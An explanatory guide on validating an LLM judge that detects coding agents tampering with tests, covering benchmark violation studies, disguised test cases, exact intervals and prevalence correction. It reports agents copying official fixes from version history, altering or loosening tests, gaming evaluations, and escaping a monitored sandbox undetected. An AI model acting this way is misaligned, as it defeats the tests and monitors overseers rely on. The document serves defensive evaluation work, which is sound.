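An agent can also get full marks in a way the benchmark's designers didn't intend. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,810 surface passes, their term for runs that received full marks, from five agent benchmarks. A surface pass is legitimate if the agent showed the ability the task is meant to test, and unearned if it didn't. Some unearned passes result from scoring errors, such as accepting an answer that contains made-up facts. An unearned pass counts as a violation only if the record shows how the agent got round the task, that it did so knowingly, and that this affected the grade or was meant to.

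Language-model judges sorted the runs, and a second judge challenged each verdict. Two of the researchers labelled 39 runs by hand. The judges matched the researchers' labels on all 31 runs where the two researchers agreed, but the judges' accuracy on the other eight, harder runs is unknown.

Results on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks, varied greatly between models. A task counts as a violation here if any of the model's passing attempts was a violation.

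| Model | Tasks passed with a violation |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 of 49 (24%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36 of 49 (73%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4 of 36 (11%) |
| GPT-5.1 | 2 of 104 (2%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71 of 104 (68%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 96 (0%) |

Many of the violating agents had found the official solution in the project's version history, which the benchmark had left readable. Older models seldom looked there, so this mattered little until models became more capable. The fall in violations among the newest models is harder to interpret. An agent that stops copying may fail the task, and failed tasks aren't counted. This explains only a little of the change for Fable 5.1, since Fable 5 had violations on 24 of the same 36 tasks (67%). But Luo and colleagues didn't give every model the same access to the version history and the internet, so the newest models may have had fewer chances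 to cheat.

If an agent passes by copying the official fix from the version history, it has no reason to tamper with the tests, and the benchmark records an honest run. The engineers would learn nothing about what the agent does when it can't find a fix.

Blocking one route to protected material may leave others open. In one SWE-bench Pro task, a repair blocked the command that an agent had used to read such material. The command no longer worked when the old run was replayed, but in one of seven new attempts an agent found another readable copy. After a repair, engineers should run agents afresh as well as replay the old exploit. They should also check that an honest agent can still pass. In a robot-modelling task, three models had copied a description from the internet. With the network blocked, each model made three new attempts, and only one of the nine passed.

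### Countermeasures and their costs

Keeping the cases private is the simplest protection against contamination, but outsiders then can't look for shortcuts or wrong labels, and have to take the score on trust. The cases also aren't fully private if the engineers send them to a model that another company hosts. Privacy doesn't prevent recognition, or stop developers from using the private score to choose between versions.

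Holding back a matched set of tasks can show whether contamination has already happened. The engineers write 80 tasks, split them at random into two sets of 40 before anyone uses them, and publish only one set. They then run each new model on both. Because the split was random, a large gap between the two results suggests that the model is familiar with the published set. A plain case and its disguised version should go into the same set, since a model that trained on one would have an advantage on the other.

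The random split has to happen when the benchmark is built. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, explains that sets written later or taken from another source differ in topic and style, so a gap between them could have nothing to do with training data. The next best option is to commission a second set that closely matches the first. GSM1k, for example, matches the mathematics benchmark GSM8K on human solve rate, number of solution steps and size of answers.

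The twin set takes up half the cases, and comparing two small halves can reveal only large differences. If a model tampers in 4 of the 40 published tasks and 10 of the 40 reserved ones, the 95% interval for the difference still includes zero. The reserved half also stops being useful if developers start choosing models by it. Still, the alternatives are weak. Searching the training data for the cases requires access to that data, and statistical tests of whether a model has seen a text often do little better than chance. A new method that Braun tried, which uses a model's internal activity, detected no contamination even in models that other researchers had deliberately trained on benchmark cases.

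Fresh variants deal with memorised wording, but people have to confirm each label, and the variants can drift in difficulty, as the shorter insider-trading prompts may have done. Engineers can instead draw new cases from recent real work. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes how OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details, and has a new model continue them. In the paper's study of GPT-5.4, this method correctly predicted the direction of change for 92% of the types of misbehaviour that became substantially more or less common, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

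Coding agents are the hardest case for this method, because another model has to invent the output of their tools. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that inconsistencies in this output can reveal the simulation, and that a setting that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. A company that uses real conversations also has to protect its users' privacy.

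Finally, the engineers should repeat the planted-fault checks for each new generation of models, because a judge that caught the old agents may miss the new ones. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, a monitor read agents' actions but not their reasoning. An account of the results in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) gives the share of attempted escapes that succeeded without raising an alarm as 45% for Mythos 5.2 and under 15% for earlier models. (The 45% leaves out the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try.)

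Repeating the checks takes new honest runs from the new agent, new faults based on how it cheats, and another round of blind labelling. The company will also need a new known-positive model, since one made from last year's agent may be too clumsy to represent this year's. It can't skip this work by assuming that recent models have stopped gaming their tests. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports December 2026 results from the safety company Gray Swan, in which the rate of gaming was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

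## Calculating the true-positive rate and its uncertainty

The engineers run the judge on their frozen set of 40 disguised twins and 40 matching harmless cases. It flags 31 of the twins, a true-positive rate of 77.5%, and 2 of the harmless cases, a false-positive rate of 5%. Both rates are rough estimates because each group has only 40 cases.

### Exact intervals

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. The textbook formula adds and subtracts about two standard errors from the observed rate, which doesn't work near 100%. If the judge catches 40 of 40 cases, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though 40 cases can't prove that the judge never misses.

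The Clopper–Pearson interval, also called the exact interval, avoids this problem. Its lower end is the true rate at which the judge would have had a 2.5% chance of catching at least as many cases as it did. Its upper end is the rate at which the judge would have had a 2.5% chance of catching that many or fewer. When the judge catches all 40, the upper end is 100% and the lower end L satisfies L⁴⁰ = 0.025, so L is about 91.2%.

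| Cases | Flagged | Rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain tampered runs | 40 of 40 | 100% | 91% to 100% |
| Disguised twins | 31 of 40 | 77.5% | 62% to 89% |
| Original honest runs | 1 of 40 | 2.5% | 0.1% to 13% |
| Matching harmless cases | 2 of 40 | 5% | 1% to 17% |

The judge flagged two matching harmless cases and one original honest run. A difference of one run is no evidence that the matching cases are harder.

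Forty cases are far too few to support a claim that the judge catches 99% of tampering. For the lower end of the interval to reach 99%, the judge would have to catch all of 368 cases. If it missed one, the engineers would need 555 cases. Some people quote a one-sided 95% limit, which lowers the number of cases needed to 299 if the judge catches them all.

### Comparing the two versions

Each twin has a plain counterpart, so the engineers can compare the judge's verdicts pair by pair.

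| | Twin caught | Twin missed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain case caught | 31 | 9 |
| Plain case missed | 0 | 0 |

McNemar's exact test uses only the pairs in which the verdict changed. If the disguise made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to change in either direction. All nine went from caught to missed. The chance of all nine changing in the same direction is 2 × (1/2)⁹, so p is about 0.004. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the drop, although the test can't identify the cause. The verdict changed from caught to missed in 22.5% of all pairs, with an exact interval of 11% to 38%.

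The test has little power when few pairs change. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), Opus 5 solved 28 of the solvable problems and Opus 4.8 solved 24. Opus 5 alone solved six problems and Opus 4.8 alone solved two, which gives p = 0.29. Another comparison in the same study had a 6–0 split, which gives p = 0.03 by itself but p = 0.125 after adjusting for multiple comparisons. The company would need a similar adjustment if it tested each kind of disguise separately.

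### Cases that share a scenario

These calculations treat every case as independent. Suppose the 40 tampered runs came from only ten bug-fixing tasks, with four variants of each. A judge that catches one variant will probably catch the other three. If it always gives all four the same verdict, a score of 40 of 40 amounts to 10 of 10, for which the exact interval is 69% to 100%. If the verdicts within a task have a correlation of 0.5, the 40 runs provide about as much information as 40/(1 + 3 × 0.5) = 16 independent runs.

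The usual remedy is a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole families of related cases. The engineers draw ten tasks at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and take all four variants of each task drawn. They calculate the detection rate, repeat the process a few thousand times, and use the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, used this method to test models that decide whether a coding agent's next action breaks a rule. The 2,643 actions belonged to 106 families, each built from one scenario, such as deploying to production. Beno kept each family entirely in either the development or the test set, and resampled the 44 test families 2,000 times. To compare two versions of the rules, Beno used the same resampled families for both.

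One model, Jev 1.14, wrongly interrupted 77 of 252 harmless actions when the rules had only short definitions and 12 when they also had examples, a reduction of 25.8 percentage points with an interval of 13.2 to 40.8. Treating the actions as independent would have given an interval of about 20 to 32, less than half as wide.

When a detector catches every positive case, the bootstrap gives an interval of zero width, as the textbook formula does, because every resample also scores 100%. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) reports a sensitivity of 1.00 with an interval of 1.00 to 1.00 for a detector that had only ten positive cases to find. For a perfect score, the engineers can use the exact interval with the number of families as the sample size, which gives a cautious but plausible range.

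Neither method accounts for changes in the model. When Beno sent identical requests to two hosted models two weeks apart, their detection rates changed by 2.5 to 3.8 points.

### What to count

The engineers also have to decide what counts as a success, such as catching a single variant or catching all four variants of a task. The judge missed nine of the 40 variants across the ten tasks, so its true-positive rate per variant is 77.5%. Those misses could fall in as few as three tasks or as many as nine, so the number of tasks in which the judge caught every variant could be anywhere from one to seven.

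Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, show how much this choice can matter. Their benchmark has 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the models had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points. (At least one of five models had failed each original question during development, so these figures don't estimate how often models fail everyday questions.)

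Kelly and colleagues measured ability rather than misbehaviour, but the same choice arises in a detector benchmark. A company that wants to know what share of tampered runs its judge will flag should count individual runs. To claim that the judge can handle a kind of tampering, the company should require it to catch every variant of that kind.

The unit of counting also affects the false-alarm rate. Without examples, Jev 1.14 gave a false alarm on 2.49% of the rule checks where the rule didn't apply. Because it checked each action against 23 rules, it interrupted 30.6% of harmless actions. Counting by action has the opposite effect on the miss rate. Jev 1.14 missed 10.7% of individual rule violations, but it missed every violation in only 3.1% of harmful actions. A developer who has to approve each interruption would care more about the rates per action.

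### Fixing the cut-off and reporting both rates

The intervals are valid only if the engineers fixed the judge's cut-off before the test. Beno set the cut-off at 0.5 and sealed the test set before running any model. Beno also counted technical errors on positive cases as misses, so a detector could not improve its score by failing to answer.

Youden's J combines both error rates into one number. It is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, or equivalently sensitivity plus specificity minus one. J is 0.975 for the company's original corpus and 0.775 − 0.05 = 0.725 for the disguised twins and their harmless matches. A judge that flags everything or flags nothing scores 0. Unlike F1, J doesn't depend directly on the share of positive cases in the corpus.

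J gives equal weight to a percentage point of missed tampering and a percentage point of false alarms. A judge that caught 95% of the twins and flagged 22.5% of the harmless cases would also score 0.725, although developers would find it far more annoying. The engineers should therefore report both rates and, at most, add J.

### Estimating how often agents tamper

The company can use these rates to estimate how often its agents tamper in ordinary work. Suppose the judge flags 80 of 1,000 runs, or 8%. Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) calls the frequency of positive tests a "bad estimate" of how common a disease is. It also gives the correction that Lee and colleagues recommend for language-model judges.

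Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it from the equation given earlier for the share of runs that a scorer fails. With *b* as the share of runs in which agents tamper, collecting the terms that contain *b* gives

flagged rate = *b* × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity),

and solving for *b* gives

*b* = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

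The denominator is Youden's J. If J is zero, the judge flags honest and tampered runs equally often and the correction is impossible.

| Runs flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected tampering rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.775 | 0.95 | 4.1% |
| 8% | 1.0 | 0.95 | 3.2% |
| 8% | 0.775 | 0.975 | 7.3% |
| 3% | 0.775 | 0.95 | −2.8% |
| 3% | 0.775 | 0.975 | 0.7% |

When the flagged rate is low, specificity affects the estimate more than sensitivity does. Using the perfect score on the plain cases as the sensitivity would lower the estimate from 4.1% to 3.2%. Using the false-positive rate from the original honest runs instead of the harder harmless cases would raise it from 4.1% to 7.3%.

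### What a negative estimate means

A tampering rate of −2.8% is impossible. The estimate is negative because the judge flagged only 3% of runs, while a specificity of 95% means it should flag about 5% even if every agent is honest. That shortfall could easily be chance in a sample of 100 runs, but in 1,000 runs it is nearly three standard deviations, so the assumed specificity is probably too low for these runs. That would be unsurprising, because the engineers measured it on harmless cases they had made to look like tampering.

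Ausvet's online calculator, *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, marks negative estimates as "<0" and warns that they are inconsistent with the assumed error rates. (Its confidence limits also treat those rates as exact, which makes the limits too narrow for a case like the company's.) Some studies replace negative estimates with zero. That is reasonable for the final figure, but the engineers should also report the original value, because readers could otherwise mistake a sign of wrong assumptions for evidence that no agent tampered.

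### The uncertainty of the corrected rate

The corrected rate is less certain than the flagged rate because the engineers also had to estimate sensitivity and specificity. Edwards and colleagues give the variance as

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *b*² × Se(1 − Se)/*m* + (1 − *b*)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/*r*] / J²,

where *p* is the flagged rate in *n* runs, and the engineers estimated sensitivity (Se) from *m* positive cases and specificity (Sp) from *r* clean ones.

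For the company, *n* is 1,000 and *m* and *r* are both 40. The corrected rate is 4.1% with a standard error of 4.7 points, so the approximate 95% interval runs from zero to 13%. About 93% of the variance comes from having only 40 harmless cases, so writing more disguised twins would hardly narrow the interval. With 1,000 harmless cases and the same error rates, it would run from about 1% to 7%.

Edwards and colleagues' example has the same weakness. In a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, 12 of 225 rapid HIV tests (5.3%) were positive. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, but its standard error was 3.7 percentage points, largely because specificity was estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

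Lee and colleagues therefore suggest labelling in two stages. A pilot with perhaps ten cases of each kind gives rough error rates. The engineers then collect more of whichever kind would narrow the interval most, which here would be harmless cases.

If the runs fall into families, the engineers can combine the correction with the bootstrap. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to judge whether pairs of comments from different reviewers of the same scientific paper made similar points. In each of 10,000 rounds, it resampled whole papers, drew new values for the model's sensitivity and specificity from the range consistent with its 164 labelled pairs, and recalculated the corrected rate.

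### When the correction misleads

The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates in the new runs as in the labelled cases. That assumption is especially risky when the company compares two agents. Suppose agent A tampers in 10% of runs and agent B in 15%, but the judge catches 90% of A's tampering and only 45% of B's, because B's tampering is subtler. With a specificity of 95%, the judge flags 13.5% of A's runs and 11% of B's. Correcting both with a sensitivity of 77.5% gives estimated tampering rates of 11.7% for A and 8.3% for B, so B appears to tamper less often than A when it actually tampers more often.

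Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this reversal in practice. On a set of biology questions, J differed by about 0.3 between two models' answers for both judges tested. Correcting for judge error with the same error rates for both models produced a confident result in the wrong direction. In a simulation where J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, this shared correction did worse than no correction.

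Fiedler recommends measuring J separately on each model's output before using the same error rates for different models, and warns that even an apparently small difference in J doesn't prove that this is safe. The company should label some runs from each agent it wants to compare.

A low J makes the corrected rate less precise even for a single agent, because its variance grows with 1/J². *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, reports its corrected rates only as a sensitivity analysis. Its main results are a lower bound, based on violations confirmed by a mechanical check, and an uncorrected estimate that also includes the judge's flags.

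### Measuring sensitivity on real runs

The 77.5% applies to disguises the engineers wrote. Real tampering is a mix of blatant and subtle cases, so the correction needs the judge's sensitivity on real runs. The engineers could label a random sample, but if 2% of runs contain tampering, they would have to read about 2,000 to find 40 cases.

Sampling flagged and unflagged runs separately takes less work. Suppose the judge flags 80 of 1,000 runs. The engineers read all 80 and a random tenth of the other 920, and find tampering in 30 flagged runs and 3 unflagged ones. Because they read only a tenth of the unflagged runs, each missed case counts as ten, and the estimated sensitivity is 30/(30 + 30), or 50%. Without this weighting, the estimate would be 30/33, or 91%.

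Mohl and colleagues used this method to check AI scanners that read records of agents' runs to find flaws in benchmarks. They aimed to have people review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged records from each benchmark, and weighted each reviewed record by the number of records it represented. One scanner, built on GPT-5.4, looked for unclear instructions about answer format. People confirmed this problem in 20 records, and the scanner had flagged 14 of them (70%). After weighting, its sensitivity was 25%, with an interval of 13% to 51%.

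The interval is wide because the estimate depends on a few missed cases with large weights. In the company's example, an exact interval for the 3 tampered runs among the 92 unflagged ones would put the judge's sensitivity between about 26% and 83%. The engineers should therefore spend more of their time on unflagged runs, even though most will contain no tampering.

Mohl and colleagues wanted 100 confirmed positives for each scanner, which would give an interval of roughly ±8.5 points at a sensitivity near 0.85. They found between 10 and 62, depending on the type of flaw. The reviewers could also see the scanners' output while they labelled the test records, which may have biased their labels towards it. Blind labelling, as for the disguised twins, would avoid this.

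### False alarms when tampering is rare

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, falls as tampering becomes rarer. Among the 40 twins and 40 harmless cases, 31 of the judge's 33 flags were correct, a precision of 94%. If agents tamper in 2% of real runs, 1,000 runs contain 20 tampered ones. The judge would flag 15 or 16 of those, along with 49 of the 980 honest runs, a precision of about 24%. If agents tamper in 0.1% of runs, precision is 1.5%.

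*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) calculates that when 0.1% of items violate a policy, about half of a detector's flags will be wrong even if its false-positive rate is only 0.1%. When violations are this rare, a tiny error in the assumed specificity can also change the corrected estimate severalfold.

*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) dealt with this when it searched police crash reports for injuries involving pregnancy, which appear in about one report in a thousand. It applied the correction only within a much smaller group of reports where such cases were far more common. The company could do the same with runs in which the agent changed a test or its settings. This would give an estimate for those runs only, so the company would need a separate check for tampering in other runs.

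### When the judge finds nothing

*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect in a set of customer transactions. In one part of the data it flagged nothing, so the correction couldn't help. The study concludes that a near-zero rate from such a judge doesn't show how common defects are.

The engineers can instead calculate how likely they were to see at least one case. If a behaviour occurs in a share *r* of *n* runs and the judge has sensitivity *s*, this probability is 1 − (1 − *rs*)ⁿ, the formula behind the sensitivity curve. For tampering in 1% of 300 runs, the probability is 95% with a perfect judge and 90% with a sensitivity of 0.775. At 0.615, the lower end of the judge's interval, it is 84%. To reach 95% with a sensitivity of 0.775, the engineers would need 386 runs.

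The formula also gives an upper limit on the tampering rate. If 300 runs produce no confirmed case, the engineers can rule out, with 95% confidence, rates above 1.0% if the judge is perfect, or above 1.3% if its sensitivity is 0.775. Mohl and colleagues chose their sample sizes this way. To rule out a flaw in more than 5% of records, they needed the reader to find no flaw in about 75 records if the reader would notice 80% of flaws, or in about 120 if the reader would notice half.

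These figures hold only if the runs are independent, each is equally likely to contain tampering, the judge's sensitivity applies to them, and a person checks every flag so that no false alarm counts as a case. If the 300 runs come from 30 projects and an agent tampers only in certain kinds of project, the effective sample may be closer to 30. The chance of detecting tampering that occurs in 1% of runs could then be as low as 26%, even with a perfect judge.

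## Deciding what a lower rate means

The judge caught all 40 plain cases of tampering but only 31 of their 40 disguised twins. The engineers can conclude that the perfect score depended on the corpus if four things are true:

1. The same judge, with the same instructions and cut-off, read both versions.
2. Each twin still contains the tampering.
3. A careful reader could find the tampering from the record.
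4. The drop is too large to be chance.

In the nine pairs where the judge caught the plain case but missed its disguised twin, its correct verdict must have depended on something the disguise removed, such as a deleted file or an admission in the agent's notes. So the company can't assume that a 100% detection rate would hold for tampering without those features.

A deleted test is real evidence, and a judge is right to use it. The judge also caught 31 twins that lacked such obvious signs, so the result doesn't show that it looks only for them.

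The new corpus can also show failures that the old one could not. Suppose the company tries a second judge that catches 38 of the twins and all 40 plain cases. Both judges would score 100% on the old corpus, so those scores would give the company no reason to prefer either. An update could also make the first judge miss half of all disguised tampering without lowering its score on the plain cases.

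But a low score doesn't by itself mean the corpus is good. If the engineers had mislabelled nine honest runs as tampered, a judge that classified every run correctly would also have scored 31 of 40.

### Rival explanations

The table lists six other explanations for the drop and how the engineers could test each one. The results of the labelling, the rewording, the second reading and the held-out test are invented.

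| Rival explanation | Check | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The disguise removed the tampering | People label the twins blind, and engineers run the faulty program against the original and altered tests | Both labellers found tampering in all 40 twins, and every program failed its original test but passed the altered one |
| The twin became unreadable or ambiguous | Engineers compare the labellers' answers and reword unrelated parts of the plain cases | The labellers agreed on every twin, and the judge still caught all 40 reworded plain cases |
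| Someone selected the twins against this judge | Engineers freeze the set before the judge reads it, then try cases written by a held-out model | The judge caught 30 of 40 new cases |
| The false-positive rate moved too | The judge reads matching harmless cases | It flagged 2 of 40, compared with 1 of 40 original honest runs |
| Chance | Engineers use the paired test and have the judge read the plain cases again | p is about 0.004, and the judge caught all 40 again |
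| The disguises are unlike anything real | Engineers compare them with tampering found in ordinary work | Not settled |

The held-out model wrote its 40 disguised cases from the same instructions as the original writer. The judge caught 75% of them, with an exact interval of 59% to 87%, which is consistent with the 77.5% it caught among the original twins. If it had caught 39 of the new cases, the engineers would have had to ask whether the original twins happened to exploit the judge's weaknesses or the held-out model wrote weaker disguises.

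The drop shows that the judge's perfect score depended on features of the plain cases, even if no real agent ever loosens a tolerance the way the twins do. But if none do, the company would have little reason to spend money on fixing the weakness. To find out whether any do, the engineers need examples of subtle tampering from real runs, including runs that the judge cleared.

### Faulty cases collect among the misses

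A label check on a random sample of twins isn't enough. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) started with 97 harmful requests. Two models each refused more than 95% of them. The researchers then automatically rewrote the requests in 1,836 ways and looked for versions that the models answered. Automated judges found 312 apparent failures, but human reviewers confirmed only 19.

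The rewriting had removed the harmful intent in 159 of the 312 cases. The reviewers read the model's response in the 135 cases where the intent had survived or was unclear. They judged that the model had not really complied in 94 of those.

In a general check of 150 rewrites, the intent had survived in 89.3%, compared with 28.2% of the apparent failures. The gap makes sense because a model is more likely to answer a request that is no longer harmful. Something similar could happen with the twins. If four of the 40 contained no tampering and the judge rightly cleared them, they would be 10% of the twins but 44% of the nine misses.

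The engineers can calculate how many such mistakes would undo their conclusion. If they had to discard three of the nine missed twins, six pairs would still have changed from caught to missed and none the other way, which gives p = 0.03. Discarding a fourth would give p = 0.06, which no longer meets the usual 5% standard for evidence of a drop.

An altered text may no longer fit its original label. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), people gave the expected label to 88.78% of original texts but only 71.86% of texts that programs had altered to fool a classifier. For two of the nine alteration methods, people did little better than chance. A classifier whose accuracy falls on such texts may be labelling them much as a person would.

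*EST-PRM* (2026) used a stricter check when it tested models that grade the steps of a mathematical argument. Three experts reviewed 500 altered arguments without knowing how each had been altered or what grade it had received. Alterations that added steps left the final answer unchanged in 99.2% of cases and the reasoning valid in 96.4%. The study also removed invalid arguments from the full set of 5,000, which left 4,687.

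### When false alarms move too

A lower true-positive rate may only mean that the judge now flags fewer runs of every kind. Suppose it had flagged 10 of the 40 original honest runs but only 1 of the 40 matching harmless cases. Youden's J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, would then be 0.75 on both sets. In that case, the engineers should try a lower cut-off before concluding that the judge is worse at recognising disguised tampering. In the actual example, J fell from 0.975 to 0.725, so a general fall in flagging doesn't explain the lower true-positive rate.

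Engineers' attempts to help a judge catch missed cases can make it miss more. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked judges to spot answers that cited an internet standard after a newer one had replaced it. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 such answers when given the texts of both standards. When it also received an incomplete record that listed the old standard as still in force, it caught only 1 of 24.

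A warning that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for three of the four judges. But it also brought back false alarms about older standards that a newer document had updated without replacing, so counting catches alone would have overstated the improvement.

Shah and colleagues could see this because they had written a matching correct answer for every wrong one. In a pilot, they used the correct answers to find that one judge flagged almost every old citation, even when the question concerned a date before the replacement existed. They also counted a catch only if the judge gave the right reason. The company's engineers should likewise read the judge's explanations for the 31 twins it caught. If it flagged some for untidy code without mentioning the altered test, it recognised the tampering in fewer than 77.5% of twins.

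### How a harder benchmark can be worse

Benchmark builders often make a test harder by keeping only the cases that models fail. According to the University of Sydney (2026), Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, excluded any question that an AI could answer at the time. When the exam came out in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and OpenAI's strongest model scored 8%.

This kind of screen also lets through questions with wrong answer keys, because the grader marks a correct answer as a failure. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that screening images this way raises the share of label errors in a benchmark. By one estimate, 11.1% of the original labels it examined were wrong. Suppose 110 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and a model matches 90% of the correct labels and 10% of the wrong ones. The model would fail on 89 correctly labelled images and 99 mislabelled ones, so more than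 half of a benchmark made from its failures would be mislabelled.

Such a high proportion can occur in practice. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) looked at 45 examples from a sentiment benchmark where a model had given the labelled answer a probability of less than about 0.7%. The label was wrong in 75% of them.

#### The physics re-grading

For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (September 2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists re-grade six physics benchmarks. Of the 308 errors the physicists found, 194 were faults in the questions or answer keys, 95 were grading mistakes, and 19 were the model's own.

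| Benchmark | Questions before and after | GPT-5.6-Sol's score before and after |
|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100, 87 | 26.5%, 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100, 74 | 13.0%, 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100, 82 | 83.0%, 92.1% |
| HLE-Physics | 202, 116 | 47.3%, 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50, 49 | 61.0%, 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70, 54 | 32.3%, 87.5% |

Some of the grading mistakes were elementary. On one PHYBench question, the correct tension in a rope was √6P/18. The model answered P/(3√6), which is the same quantity, but the automatic grader gave it no credit.

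The scores before and after correction don't always cover the same questions, which matters most for HLE-Physics, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam. The physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt in a separate run, and removed 86 of them. If the model had also failed all 86 in the scored run, removing them would alone have raised its score from 47.3% to 82.3%. The removals were justified, since a question with a wrong answer key can't measure anything. But nobody checked whether a wrong key or a lenient grader had helped the model on other questions, so the corrected score may be somewhat too high.

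CMT-Benchmark gives the cleanest comparison. Physicists reviewed every question, whether or not the model had passed it. They repaired 29, dropped one and kept the same grading method. The model's score rose by 26 points. Some repairs added an assumption that the question needed, but Ansari and colleagues say this did not make the physics easier.

The errors also affected comparisons between models. Before the correction, Gemini 3.1 Pro led GPT-5.6-Sol by 20 points on PHYBench, and afterwards the two were level. Someone who judged PHYBench by its low scores and wide gaps would have overestimated how well it separated models.

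#### The Terminal-Bench study

In *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026) studied 639 tasks that agents attempt on the command line, including 125 that no agent had legitimately passed. They compared the agents' attempts with several controls, such as the task author's solution, which should pass, and an empty solution, which should fail.

| Finding | Tasks |
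|---|---|
| The author's solution works and no other fault appeared | 78 |
| The author's solution fails | 14 |
| At least half of the failures came from the computing environment | 8 |
| Only a trick against the grader passes | 4 |
| Too little evidence to tell | 21 |

Two tasks scored zero for different reasons. On one, agents failed all 33 attempts, although the author's solution passed. On the other, the environment broke in all 18 attempts before the agents could do any substantial work.

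Of the 47 tasks, 21 merely lack evidence, so the study doesn't show that all 47 are defective. It also doesn't prove that the other 78 are hard for the right reason. For 53 of them, the team had only one run of the author's solution, and agents may have failed at something incidental, such as installing software.

Pass rates couldn't have revealed the faults in the tasks that reviewers had rejected from the benchmark. Agents passed the ambiguous ones 17% of the time on average and the broken or unpredictable ones 18% of the time, but a hard, valid task would also produce rates that low.

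For the company's twins, the equivalent of the author's solution is a person who finds the tampering from the same record the judge reads, and the equivalent of the empty solution is an honest run that the judge should clear.

### Why 77.5% is not the judge's true rate

After finding that 100% was too optimistic, the engineers might be tempted to report 77.5% as the judge's real detection rate. But both figures describe the judge on cases that somebody chose. If a share *d* of tampering is disguised in the way the twins are, and the rest is plain, the overall rate is

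(1 − *d*) × 100% + *d* × 77.5%.

The judge catches 97.75% of the tampering if a tenth of it is disguised and 88.75% if half is. This difference is an example of the spectrum effect, since the judge is the same in both cases.

The 77.5% is an average over different disguises. Suppose the engineers had changed only the agent's notes in 20 of the twins, and in the other 20 the agent had loosened a test instead of deleting it. The judge might have caught 19 of the first group (95%) and 12 of the second (60%). A corpus with more loosened tests would give a lower overall rate, and the engineers could raise the rate by writing more twins with altered notes. They could also use the separate rates to see what to fix.

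Quan and colleagues found a similar spread in their collection of reward-hacking cases. Qwen 3.5 Flash classified 93.1% of all cases correctly. Its accuracy was 99.1% on cases about tampering with the code that calculates the reward, but 72.1% on cases about interfering with the test environment, for example by changing a timeout. The environment category had at most 43 of the roughly 5,000 examples, so it hardly affected the overall figure. With so few examples, the 72.1% is only a rough estimate.

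Two similar rates can also have different causes. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) tested a program that looks for made-up claims in text about company finances. The program caught 98.9% of overt errors, 53.4% of unsupported amounts and 54.3% of implicit claims. Of the 34 missed amounts, 32 came from one experimental condition, where people had objected to bare figures such as "3.3 billion", so the program had a specific gap that developers could try to close. Human annotators often disagreed about implicit claims (kappa was 0.451), so some of those misses may reflect unclear labels. The program also wrongly flagged 12% of the texts without implicit claims.

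The company should therefore publish a detection rate for each type of tampering, next to the false-positive rate on matching harmless cases. If it also wants an overall rate, it has to explain where its mix of cases came from. The best basis is a random sample of real runs that people have labelled, including runs the judge cleared. Without such a sample, the company can give the range from 77.5% to 100% and show how the rate changes with the share of disguised cases.

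Even a well-measured mix can go out of date. If the company trains its agents to avoid being flagged by the judge, they may learn to tamper in ways it misses. Disguised tampering would become more common, and the overall rate would fall even if the judge stayed the same.

### If the judge catches every twin

Suppose the judge had caught all 40 twins instead of 31. The engineers should first check that the disguise worked, by giving the twins to the crude rule or word counter they used to look for shortcuts. If that also catches nearly all of them, the obvious signs are still there and the test has shown little.

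Suppose the judge catches all 40 twins and still flags few of the harmless matches. If the crude rule now fails and the labels are sound, the judge's success didn't depend on the features the engineers removed. The exact 95% confidence interval for its catch rate on twins of this kind is 91% to 100%.

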